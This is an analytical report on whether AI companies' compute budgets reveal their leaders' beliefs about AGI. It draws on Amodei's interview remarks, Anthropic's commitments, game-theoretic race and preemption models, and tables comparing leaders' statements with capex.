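Buying too little compute is much less dangerous than buying too much. In a simplified example, Amodei supposed that $50 billion of compute used to serve customers supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a company that bought $250 billion of compute to prepare for fivefold growth could handle $750 billion of revenue if demand instead grew tenfold, as long as it used none of its compute for research. It would lose a quarter of the possible sales. It could not sustain this for long, but it would be very profitable in the meantime.

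Patel objected that a country of geniuses would not have to wait for slow customers, because the AI systems could start their own companies or work on improving AI. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns, and asked whether $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. Patel thought it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei granted some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He also pointed out that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by the middle of 2027.

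He thought the industry as a whole was already heading for the scale Patel had in mind. By his estimate, it was building 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and would roughly triple that each year, reaching about 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, 300 gigawatts would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. He worked out these projections in his head. They show what he expects others to do, but they aren't evidence that anyone has committed the money.

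Patel's argument also assumes that the most confident leaders will spend the most. Ma's (2026) account of the interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, compares Anthropic's plan to spend $50 billion on American data centres with Amazon's budget of $200 billion for 2026 alone. Amodei said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals and accused unnamed companies of not understanding the risks they were taking. He has an interest in making restraint sound prudent, but his explanation is at least consistent. If he is right about his rivals, some of the largest budgets reflect poor planning more than strong belief in AGI.

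### How much a confident bettor should stake

The Kelly rule, a formula from the theory of gambling, shows why strong belief and moderate spending can go together. It is meant for someone who bets repeatedly and wants their capital to grow as fast as possible over time. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *b* the net profit on each dollar staked if the bet wins, and *f* the share of capital staked. A win multiplies the bettor's capital by 1 + *bf*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The long-run growth rate is

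p · ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

and it is highest when

f = p − (1 − p)/b

If a bet has a 50% chance of winning and a net payoff of three dollars per dollar staked, the best stake is 0.5 − 0.5/3, or one third of capital. The next table shows how larger stakes affect someone who starts with $100.

| Share staked | After a win | After a loss | After one win and one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $200 | $67 | $133 |
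| Two thirds | $300 | $33 | $100 |
| 90% | $370 | $10 | $37 |
| 100% | $400 | $0 | $0 |

The bet doubles the stake on average. Yet a bettor who stakes two thirds of their money each time has no long-run growth, and one who stakes everything is ruined by a single loss.

Under the rule, the stake can never exceed the probability of winning, however large the prize. With a 50% chance of winning a hundred dollars for every dollar staked, the best stake would still be only 49.5%. The rule therefore contradicts the claim that a payoff of many trillions would justify spending almost everything.

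Confidence matters more. With the same threefold payoff, someone who sees a 25% chance should stake nothing, while someone who sees a 90% chance should stake 87%. Amodei's 90% is the chance that the technology will exist within ten years, which doesn't by itself justify a huge budget. A data centre pays off only if the technology arrives and customers pay for it before the chips wear out. If a leader thinks the technology has a 70% chance of arriving in time, and customers a 70% chance of paying for it if it does, the odds that the purchase pays off are about even.

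The rule fits companies only loosely. A losing gambler loses the whole stake, but a company can often resell its chips or rent them out. If a losing bettor got half the stake back, the best stake at even odds would rise from 33% to 83%. Companies can also raise new money, and investors who own shares in many companies may want each of them to take larger risks, because one bankruptcy would not ruin them. But if demand for AI disappoints, everyone's chips will lose value at once, and a buyer with a long contract will have to keep paying for capacity it no longer needs. A believer's best stake could therefore be well above or below a third.

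### Demand overtook the plan

Anthropic's revenue in 2026 grew at close to the tenfold rate that Amodei had refused to bet on. By September, its annualised revenue had passed $50 billion, the year-end figure for fivefold growth. It reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Two more months of the same growth would bring it to about $101 billion, almost exactly the year-end figure for tenfold growth.

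Anthropic had not bought enough compute. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that the company's executives realised late in 2025 that they were running out. Anthropic was using capacity it had bought 12–18 months earlier, and it limited free use of its products and raised some prices. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

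Amodei had told Patel that a profit in this industry means a company underestimated demand. Anthropic had told investors that it expected to become profitable in 2028, but it made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. It then bought extra compute at short notice, which usually costs more per unit, and made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to those purchases. Revenue still grew by 47% that quarter, so weak demand did not cause the loss.

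The company also signed contracts for later years. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware compiled the terms of the largest deals from the October 2026 prospectus.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Anthropic's right to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | Five years per lease | None, except on default |
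| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
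| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Partial, mainly if Lambda misses deadlines |

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they cover different dates and kinds of obligation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* contrasts a Reuters figure of at least $518 billion, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, with a MarketWatch estimate of up to $807 billion that includes conditional spending. Anthropic's own figure in November was $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

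Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's annualised revenue in October already exceeded this amount, although the company also has to pay staff and other costs, and any compute it rents at short notice would add to the bill. The $70.7 billion is about 7% of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei had ruled out. Even after its run of deals, Anthropic was still buying far less than Patel thought a believer should. Two people told The Indian Express that Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, which is slower than the threefold yearly growth Amodei described for the industry.

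### Belief or revenue

The order of events suggests that revenue drove the purchases. Amodei forecast powerful AI by 2026 or 2027 in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, well before the shortage. His belief stayed roughly the same while demand grew beyond what Anthropic could supply, so the belief cannot explain why the contracts multiplied in 2026.

Anthropic also had far more money. Investors valued it at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Its minimum commitments were about 30% of its valuation at the end of 2025 and about 28% in the middle of 2026. A leader who always commits the same share of a company's value would have increased purchases by about this much with no change in belief. But valuation is an imperfect measure of what a company can afford to lose. Commitments also grew faster than the valuation later in the year. Anthropic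 added about $245 billion in new minimums after June, this time including leases, while the November share offering valued it at only slightly more than $1 trillion.

Revenue alone can't explain contracts of this length. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026, customers had signed for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic's minimum compute purchases were about 25 times as large. Most customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Its leaders must therefore have expected much more growth, though they could have done so without expecting AGI.

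Other evidence suggests larger ambitions. Serving customers took up at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to research, training and internal use. According to thezvi, the prospectus's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A company that cared only about current customers would probably have given them more compute during a shortage.

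Revenue may also have changed what Amodei believed. In February, his main doubt was how soon customers would pay for powerful AI, and the revenue growth that followed was evidence that they would pay quickly. This would justify a larger purchase even if his technical forecast hadn't changed. If so, the timing of the contracts can't show how much revenue and belief each contributed to the decision to sign them.

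Believers can also have reasons other than bankruptcy to hold back. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly because of risks such as misuse and loss of control. Leaders who expect powerful AI soon may want less compute for training if they fear it than if they welcome it. Anthropic nevertheless kept adding capacity that autumn. A sceptic running the company would have faced the same shortage and bought more compute too, though perhaps on shorter contracts.

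## The view that competition makes sceptics and believers spend alike

On this view, the fear of being left behind leads leaders who doubt that AGI is near to approve much the same budgets as leaders who expect it soon. Rivals who build as if AGI were near will waste money if they are wrong, but if they are right, they may take customers from a company that did not build. A large budget would therefore be poor evidence of what any one leader expects.

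### One purchase and three thresholds

Suppose a company can buy a data centre for $100 billion. If AGI comes, the data centre brings in $1,000 billion. If AGI comes and only the company's rivals have built one, the company loses $500 billion of its existing business. If AGI does not come, the chips are worth $60 billion for ordinary uses such as search, advertising and cloud computing. These numbers are illustrative.

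The table shows how likely AGI must be to justify the purchase. The probability of AGI is *p*, and the other figures are in billions of dollars. Buying avoids the loss to rivals, so that loss counts in favour of buying.

| What the leader considers | Condition for buying | Lowest probability that justifies buying |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | 1,000p > 100 | 10% |
| The prize and the loss to rivals | 1,000p + 500p > 100 | 6.7% |
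| The prize, the loss and the ordinary uses | 1,000p + 500p + 60(1 − p) > 100 | 2.8% |

A leader who considers all three buys at a probability of 3% and also at 60%. The two leaders expect very different results, however.

| Leader's probability of AGI | Expected result of buying | Expected result of not buying |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | −$11.8 billion | −$15 billion |
| 60% | +$524 billion | −$300 billion |

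The sceptic expects to lose money on the data centre but buys it anyway, because holding back would cost more. An observer who knew all the other numbers could conclude only that the buyer puts the probability of AGI above 2.8%. The purchase would not help the observer tell a leader at 3% from one at 60%, because both would buy and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

The ordinary uses lower the threshold more than rivalry does. With the ordinary uses but no loss to rivals, it would be 4.3%. Customers were already queuing for capacity in 2026, so some of the spending that looks like a race may simply be a response to demand.

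Competition can also discourage building. If five companies build and share the prize equally, each receives $200 billion. A leader would then need a probability of at least 29% to buy if there were no loss to rivals, but the loss brings that threshold back down to about 6%.

These calculations assume that rivals are certain to build. A leader at 3% builds only if they think the chance that rivals will build is above about 79%. If every leader in the industry is at 3%, they all build when each expects the others to, and none build when each expects the others to hold back. The same beliefs about AGI can therefore produce a boom or no spending at all. One leader at 60%, who builds in either case, could be enough to start the boom if the others know about it.

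### Racing for one prize

In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analysed research races in which the first company to make a discovery takes the whole reward. They found that companies can spend more than is best for society, because each counts a prize taken from a rival as a gain.

In a simple case, a discovery is worth $1,000 billion, each company that enters the race spends $100 billion, and all have the same chance of winning. Up to ten companies can enter without expecting a loss. If ten enter, they spend the full value of the discovery between them, although one company alone might have made the discovery for $100 billion, perhaps somewhat later.

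Total spending in this race still depends on what the companies believe. If they thought the discovery had only a 50% chance of working, the expected prize would be $500 billion and only five would enter. Each entrant would spend the same $100 billion as before, so the industry's total would fall but the budget of any company that stayed in would not change.

Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, describes a race in which even total investment may be weak evidence of what leaders believe. The paper is mainly about people who compete through education, but it applies the same model to companies that train AI. If a model's earnings rise exponentially with its skill, each improvement is worth more than the last, and companies invest until they can borrow no more. Kuhle points to Google, which planned $185 billion of AI capital spending for 2026 after a cash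 flow of $165 billion in 2025.

If companies invested up to their borrowing limits, their budgets would show what lenders allow. But Kuhle's result that they do so depends on how much skill each extra dollar buys. In one of Kuhle's examples, skill grows only with the logarithm of spending, and a company's best budget can then be below its limit. The paper does not estimate this relationship for AI models.

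Races also affect when companies buy. Preemption means investing earlier or more than one otherwise would, so that a rival does not get there first. In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modelled it with two companies that can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. In the invented example below, coming first is worth $130 billion before costs, and coming second is worth $50 billion after costs. The technology's cost stops falling in 2030.

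| Year | Cost | Gain from being first | Gain from being second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion |
| 2027 | $90 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |
| 2028 | $80 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| 2029 | $70 billion | $60 billion | $50 billion |
| 2030 | $60 billion | $70 billion | $50 billion |

A company without a rival would wait until 2030 to buy. With a rival, each company would rather buy first in 2029 than second, so each tries to buy slightly before the other. The purchase date moves earlier until it reaches 2028, when being first is no better than being second. The purchase comes two years early even though neither company has changed its mind about the technology. An outsider who overlooked the rivalry would think the buyer had become more optimistic.

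### Reasons to wait

Companies also have a reason to wait despite competitive pressure. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain that a company making a purchase it cannot undo gives up the chance to learn more first. Buying now can therefore be a mistake even if the purchase would be profitable on average.

Suppose the leader in the data-centre example will know within a year whether AGI is coming. If it isn't, a leader who waited avoids the $40 billion that the data centre would have lost. The danger is that rivals may take all the available chips and power in the meantime. Let *k* be the chance that a company that waits gets shut out in this way. If AGI comes, being shut out turns a gain of $900 billion into a loss of $500 billion, a difference of $1,400 billion. Buying now is better if

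1,400 · p · k > 40 · (1 − p)

For a leader who puts the probability of AGI at 60%, a 2% chance of being shut out is enough to justify buying now, but a leader who puts it at 3% needs the chance of being shut out to be at least 92%. Two leaders who would otherwise make the same purchase may therefore act differently if they can wait. A sceptic who buys early probably believes that a company that waits will almost certainly miss out.

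Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites a 2002 model by Helen Weeds in which rivals both delay investing when there is enough uncertainty.

*The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses a thought experiment to separate belief in AI from the rush to build. It argues that someone who was certain AI would matter as much as the internet did, and who controlled the only AI company in the world, would build slowly. The company would wait for some revenue, see how its liquid cooling performed and put power plants in the right places, rather than commit to several years of construction at once.

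Someone who expects fast progress has a further reason to delay, because new models and chips could make today's data centres outdated. Once companies have clusters of 100,000 chips, they have to find other uses for their clusters of 25,000. The essay concludes that the argument over capex is more about how fast to spend than how much to spend eventually, and that a believer can reasonably think companies are building too fast.

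This argument is more convincing for a technology on the scale of the internet than for AGI. The planner in Epoch AI's GATE model has no rivals either, but may still hurry because each year of delay means forgoing trillions of dollars of output. The shortage of computing capacity in 2026 also suggests that there is still demand for older chips.

Sequoia Capital attributes much of the companies' haste to competition. When Microsoft expands, Amazon has a reason to follow, and Amazon's expansion then puts pressure on Microsoft. Land, power and labour are scarce, so whatever one company buys is unavailable to the others. Smaller companies fear that they will never get another chance. Sequoia adds that the largest companies could easily justify each round of spending because they had plenty of money, though most now have to borrow.

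Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, described a similar competition for compute in an April 2026 interview. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he compared it to musical chairs and named memory chips and chip factory output as the main limits. Such shortages raise the chance that a company that waits will be unable to get compute, which strengthens the case for buying early. But Pichai also said that they limit how far any laboratory can get ahead, which makes being first less valuable.

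### Building capacity to keep rivals out

A company may also build to defend a business it already has. Sequoia Capital noted in an essay that cloud computing was a $250 billion market at the time, and that only companies able to absorb large write-offs could compete in AI infrastructure. Overbuilding might therefore be a rational way to keep competitors out.

Michael Spence showed in 1977 that an established company can deter newcomers by building more capacity than it needs, because they then expect high output and low prices if they enter. In 1980, Avinash Dixit pointed out that this works only if the company would use the extra capacity once a newcomer arrived. Building in advance makes that more likely, because the company has already paid for the plant and only has to cover its running costs.

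Suppose a company earns $200 billion if it has the market to itself and $80 billion if a newcomer enters. If spending $50 billion on extra capacity keeps the newcomer out, the company is left with $150 billion, so even a leader who thinks AGI has no chance of arriving could approve the spending.

Little evidence suggests that hyperscalers are building mainly to keep newcomers out. In 2026 their customers wanted more capacity than they could supply, so they were not holding much of it idle as a warning to rivals. Google also provides chips to Anthropic, whose AI models compete with its own, and it would be unlikely to do so if it were determined to keep newcomers out.

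### A race that can make everyone worse off

Tan, a finance researcher, models a later stage of the race, when two players can each deploy AGI and have to decide whether to go first. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it and *π* the chance that it works as intended. If it does not, each player suffers a harm of *D*. The player that comes second receives a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

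First player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second player: SπV − (1 − π)D

The harm appears in both payoffs because a catastrophe would strike both players no matter who caused it. It therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better if *V* is above

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

This threshold doesn't depend on *D*, so a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. But going first has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is above

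(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Between the two thresholds is what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off.

Suppose deployment costs 100, AGI has an 80% chance of working as intended, failure does 1,000 of harm to each player, and the second player gains nothing from AGI. A player prefers to go first if AGI is worth more than 125, but expects a net gain only if it is worth more than 375. At a value of 200, the expected payoff is −140 for going first and −200 for going second. If the harm were five times larger, the threshold for a net gain would rise to 1,375, but the threshold for going first would still be 125.

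The threshold for going first depends heavily on the second player's share of the value. If that share is a quarter, the threshold doubles to 250. If the players share the value equally, neither has a reason to go first.

Players who think they are safer than their rivals have another reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of working as intended and its rival's only 70%, going first reduces the expected harm by 100, which in this example covers the entire cost of deployment. Tan cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as leaders who justify speed this way. If Tan is right, a leader's fear of AGI could increase spending as well as restrain it.

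Tan's model concerns deployment under shared catastrophic risk, not data-centre budgets. Its players already have AGI within reach, so the model includes no probability that AGI will arrive and cannot show what a sceptic would build. The players do choose the smaller of two expected losses, as the leader at 3% did in the data-centre example. But the cost of an unneeded data centre falls mainly on the company that built it, so it does not cancel out of that company's decision the way a shared catastrophe does. Leaders who might build too much therefore have more reason for caution than the players in this model.

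Tan also assumes that the rival will go ahead, and contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins. If the potential harm is larger than the advantage of being first, those players can settle into mutual restraint, just as the leaders at 3% could all refrain from building.

### How Zuckerberg and Pichai explain their budgets

Some leaders reason this way. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said that an AI collapse was "definitely a possibility" and compared the boom with earlier railway and internet bubbles. According to Lazarus (2025), in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*, he thought that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was riskier. He argued that a company that planned for superintelligence (AI that outperforms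 people) to arrive in five years would be "out of position" if it arrived in three.

Zuckerberg's argument does not require much confidence in the earlier date. Suppose building too early wastes $200 billion and being late costs $1,800 billion (the second figure is invented for this example). Building for the earlier date then makes sense if that date has more than a 10% chance of being right.

Meta's explanation to investors the following month resembled two parts of the data-centre example, the prize and the ordinary uses. According to Meta's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company planned to build capacity early to be ready for the large opportunities in the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence took longer, Meta's existing business would use the extra compute. In the worst case, the company would build less until it needed all the capacity it already had.

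Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that Meta had committed up to $200 billion to AI before anyone could tell him it would work (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*). *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) describes AI spending as a strain on Meta's profit and free cash flow, with capex nearly double that of a year earlier.

Zuckerberg's comments show how a leader who is unsure of the date might prepare for the earliest plausible one. They are weaker evidence that a sceptic would do the same, because he was comparing three years with five, and both would count as short timelines in this debate.

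Pichai's explanation is closer to one a sceptic could give. On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, a Barclays analyst asked him whether hyperscalers might be about to overbuild. He replied that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and that the company could use any excess infrastructure elsewhere. He mentioned Search, YouTube and the cloud business in his answer, but not AGI.

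Lake (2025), in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says there won’t be just one winner*, reports Pichai's view that the AI race will have several winners. In Tan's model, that would make coming second worth something and weaken the pressure to be first.

Pichai later put more emphasis on customer demand. Google's yearly capex had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion by April 2026, and PPC Land reports that he attributed this to demand that Google could not fully meet. In *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026), he announced that cloud revenue had risen 82% in a year. With sales growing this fast, Google would have had good reason to build a great deal even without rivals, so we cannot tell from its budget alone how much of the spending was due to competition.

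Both leaders were speaking in public and had large budgets to defend. Telling shareholders that the company can't risk falling behind is easier than giving them a date for AGI, which could turn out to be wrong. Microsoft's executives expressed their worry about Google in private, which makes it better evidence in this respect.

### A race needs a prize

Someone who thinks spending reveals belief can reply that companies race only if there is something to win or lose. In the data-centre example, a leader who gives AGI no chance expects to lose $40 billion by buying and nothing by holding back, so they don't buy. Rivalry means leaders need less belief to buy, but someone still has to think that AGI or a large AI market is a real possibility.

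The threshold of 2.8% is so low partly because the prize is ten times the cost. With a prize of $200 billion and a loss to rivals of $100 billion, the threshold would be about 17%. Competition can therefore explain heavy spending by leaders who think AGI is very unlikely to come soon only if they also think it would be enormously valuable.

But companies could also be competing for something other than AGI. Suppose rivals' data centres would take $50 billion of a company's cloud business whether or not AGI arrives. A leader who is sure AGI won't arrive would then still buy the $100 billion data centre, because losing $40 billion is better than losing $50 billion. Wachter and Wachter's caveat that rivals may together build more capacity than the whole market needs also applies to an ordinary cloud market.

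Even if companies are competing to build AGI, a leader who approves a budget may not believe in AGI. A rival who does believe in it can start the spending, and sceptics may then spend too to protect themselves. The industry's total spending could therefore be reasonable evidence that some leaders take AGI seriously, but it wouldn't show which ones.

A single purchase doesn't show whether a leader puts the probability of AGI at 3% or 60%, but a change in conditions could. In the example, the leader at 3% would pay at most about $103 billion for the data centre, and the leader at 60% would pay up to $924 billion. If the price rose to $110 billion, or if the rivals clearly stopped building, only the believer would still buy. Real leaders also choose how many data centres to build, and a believer has more reason to keep adding them for as long as suppliers can deliver.

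## Comparing what leaders say with what their companies spend

If belief in AGI drives spending, companies whose leaders are committed to AGI should spend more relative to their size than companies whose leaders are sceptical. Testing this requires classifying leaders' views without using their companies' budgets.

In TBPN Digest's *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape* (2025), a summary of a talk show, the hosts rated ten leaders on how much they believed in AGI and how much their companies needed it. They put Andy Jassy of Amazon among the sceptics partly because Amazon was disciplined about building data centres. They thought Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had moved towards belief, and cited Meta's rising capex. They also reasoned that Jensen Huang of Nvidia would keep every chip if he truly expected AGI. Comparing these ratings with capex would show a relationship, but only because the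 hosts had used spending to judge belief.

This report therefore classifies leaders only by what they say. It applies the earlier definitions of AGI-committed and AGI-sceptical to each leader's newest dated statement, and counts a forecast of something stronger than AGI as a forecast of AGI. Leaders who fit neither definition are classified as unclear, including those who say nothing about AGI, since their silence doesn't show that they doubt it.

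### The companies that own their data centres

In the next table, the five hyperscalers' 2025 spending comes from Wachter and Wachter. Their 2026 plans come from Fitzgerald's October tally, except Oracle's, which comes from aktiencheck. The revenue figures, and the spending figures for Apple and IBM, come from the companies' annual reports. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, Oracle's in May and Apple's in September. An asterisk marks a statement from 2025.

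| Company | Leader's statement | Coding | 2025 capex | 2026 plan | 2025 capex relative to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, November 2026: "AGI-pilled" about the economy and politics | Unclear | $65 billion | $170 billion | 23% |
| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai, June 2025*: AGI probably slightly after 2030 | Leans committed | $91 billion | $195–205 billion | 23% |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy, October 2026: a "once in a lifetime opportunity", with no date for AGI | Unclear | $132 billion | $220 billion | 18% |
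| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025*: superintelligence is in sight | Committed | $72 billion | $135–145 billion | 36% |
| Oracle | Larry Ellison, 2025*: sceptical, by the talk-show hosts' account | Unclear | $21 billion | $92.5 billion (year to May 2027) | 37% |
| Apple | Tim Cook, August 2025*: AI is as big as the internet or bigger | Unclear | $13 billion | – | 3% |
| IBM | Arvind Krishna, December 2025*: at most a 1% chance that current technology leads to AGI | Sceptical | Under $2 billion | – | Under 3% |

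Meta and IBM fit the idea that leaders' views on AGI predict spending. Meta, whose leader says superintelligence is in sight, spends more than a third of its revenue on capex, while IBM, whose leader dismisses the prospect, spends almost none. Pichai's stance only leans towards commitment, since he has also said that the exact definition of AGI matters little.

Oracle fits the pattern badly because it spends the largest share of its revenue on capex, although Ellison, its co-founder and chairman, struck the talk-show hosts as philosophically sceptical of AGI. Its planned capex for the year to May 2027 exceeds the $90 billion of revenue that Wachter and Wachter say it expects that year. The hosts' impression is weak evidence of what Ellison thinks, so his view counts as unclear.

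Amazon has the largest budget in dollars, and Jassy defends it without mentioning AGI. Fitzgerald counts no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's reports for the third quarter of 2026. Jassy instead gave investors a bold sales forecast, saying that Amazon's cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years.

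### The developers

Capex is a poor measure of investment for companies that mostly rent their computers. The next table instead gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that three developers were using in December 2025. It also gives the capital raised by Safe Superintelligence, a small laboratory led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

| Developer | Leader's statement | Coding | Compute or capital |
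|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, January 2025*: OpenAI knows how to build AGI | Committed | 1.74 million H100 equivalents |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, February 2026: 90% chance within ten years | Committed | 1.19 million H100 equivalents |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, May 2026: AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence within five years | Committed | 0.62 million H100 equivalents |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, November 2025*: human-level learning in five to 20 years | Committed to the aim, unclear on the date | About $3 billion raised by November 2025 |

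The companies of three leaders with the same coding differ almost threefold in compute, and Musk's has the least, although he makes the largest forecasts. Wachter and Wachter quote his prediction that within five years, companies will be adding a few hundred gigawatts of AI capacity in space every year. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, says in its share prospectus that it aims to launch 100 gigawatts a year, starting as early as 2028. At the $12.5 billion per gigawatt that Wachter and Wachter use for data centres on the ground, that would cost $1.25 trillion a year, more than they expect all five hyperscalers to spend in 2027. Musk's forecasts therefore imply a far larger budget than his company has had so far.

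The ratio of compute spending to revenue can also mislead for a young company like Anthropic. By the figures given earlier, Anthropic's compute cost 2.5 times its revenue in early 2025 and just under half its revenue 15 months later. The ratio fell because revenue grew, not because Amodei had lost faith in AGI.

### What Nadella has said

Microsoft is the most important case for the argument that sceptics and believers spend alike, because Nadella has often sounded doubtful about AGI while approving enormous budgets. In June 2023 he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". In February 2025 he told Patel that a company declaring it had reached AGI was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". He wanted to see the world economy growing by 10% a year first.

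This test is much harder to meet than the definition of AGI used elsewhere in this debate. AI could do most cognitive work as well as people and still fail the test for years if companies were slow to reorganise. Nadella expected them to be slow, and compared the change to the spread of lean manufacturing, which required managers to redesign whole processes.

Patel asked Nadella the same question he later asked Amodei. If a world economy of about $100 trillion grew by 10%, it would add $10 trillion a year, so why was Microsoft spending $80 billion and not $800 billion? Nadella agreed that that much growth would need more compute, but said that supply and demand have to match at some point. He used Microsoft's revenue from running models for customers to judge how fast to build.

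He also doubted that one company would take the whole market. He argued that corporate customers want several suppliers and that open-source models would limit what the owner of a closed model could charge. He expected the industry to overbuild and was looking forward to leasing cheap capacity in 2027 and 2028. These views don't depend on when AGI will come, so a leader who expected it in 2028 could share them all and still prefer to rent.

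*Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and concludes from this interview and another later in 2025 that he doesn't expect AGI any time soon. In the second interview, Nadella granted that a single model deployed everywhere and learning from everything would win outright, but he didn't think this would happen in every field, region and market at once. One commenter was less sure of the post's conclusion, and pointed out that people have general intelligence and are still good at different things. The commenter has a point, since a world with many competing AGIs would also fit Nadella's answer.

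In November 2026, Nadella described himself as "AGI-pilled", slang for taking the arrival of AGI very seriously. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026), quoting The Verge, reports that he meant he was asking how the economy and politics would be organised around AGI. He worried that if one model gained a monopoly, it could become a health company, a bank or even the government, and he asked what role would be left for firms and their workers. He did not say when he expected AGI.

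Nadella's newest statement therefore makes him neither sceptical nor committed, so Microsoft is a weaker example of a sceptic's company spending heavily in 2026. His 2025 statements about AGI, however, were dismissive, and Microsoft still spent 23% of its revenue on capex that year. Alphabet, whose leader expected AGI soon after 2030, spent the same share. The two companies have similar businesses, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that competition and demand affect spending more than leaders' views on AGI do.

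### The productivity jump behind each budget

Raw budgets and shares of revenue don't account for how much a company was already spending before the boom. Wachter and Wachter correct for this by estimating the productivity jump implied by each company's budget separately, starting from what that company spent in 2022.

The results depend heavily on the starting year. The next table compares the original results with a second calculation that uses the same formula and data but starts from each company's 2023 capex.

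| Company | Leader's coding | Jump, starting from 2022 | Jump, starting from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Unclear | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Unclear, sceptical in 2025 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Alphabet | Leans committed | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Meta | Committed | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon | Unclear | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Meta ranks fourth in both columns, although it should be near the top if leaders' views on AGI predicted spending. The leaders of the two companies above Alphabet sounded doubtful in 2025.

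Oracle's first figure is high largely because the company started small. It spent only $5 billion in 2022, which implies a capital stock of $20 billion, and its expected spending for 2024–2027 is almost ten times that. Starting from 2023, when Oracle spent $9 billion, cuts its jump to 3.6, even though its later budgets and its leader's beliefs are the same. The gap between the highest and lowest company also shrinks from about 4 to 1.3.

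Meta's increase, by contrast, looks modest because its spending was already high by the starting year, 2022. Its capex had risen to $31 billion, from about $19 billion a year earlier, as it rebuilt its data centres for AI and pursued virtual reality. Measured from 2021, Meta's increase would be 3.7-fold, about the same as Microsoft's in the first column. Starting Microsoft a year earlier would raise its figure too, so this doesn't put Meta ahead, but it does show that the exact order shouldn't be given much weight.

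Amazon's capex includes warehouses, which obscure part of the increase in its cloud spending. According to Fitzgerald, the cloud business has typically made up 44% of Amazon's capex over ten years. In the third quarter of 2026 it was $51 billion out of $79 billion, or 65%. Using a cloud share of 44% for 2022 and 65% for 2024–2027 would raise Amazon's jump from 2.0 to about 2.7. Amazon would then overtake Meta in the first column, and Meta, whose leader is the most clearly committed of the five, would be last.

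### How little five companies can show

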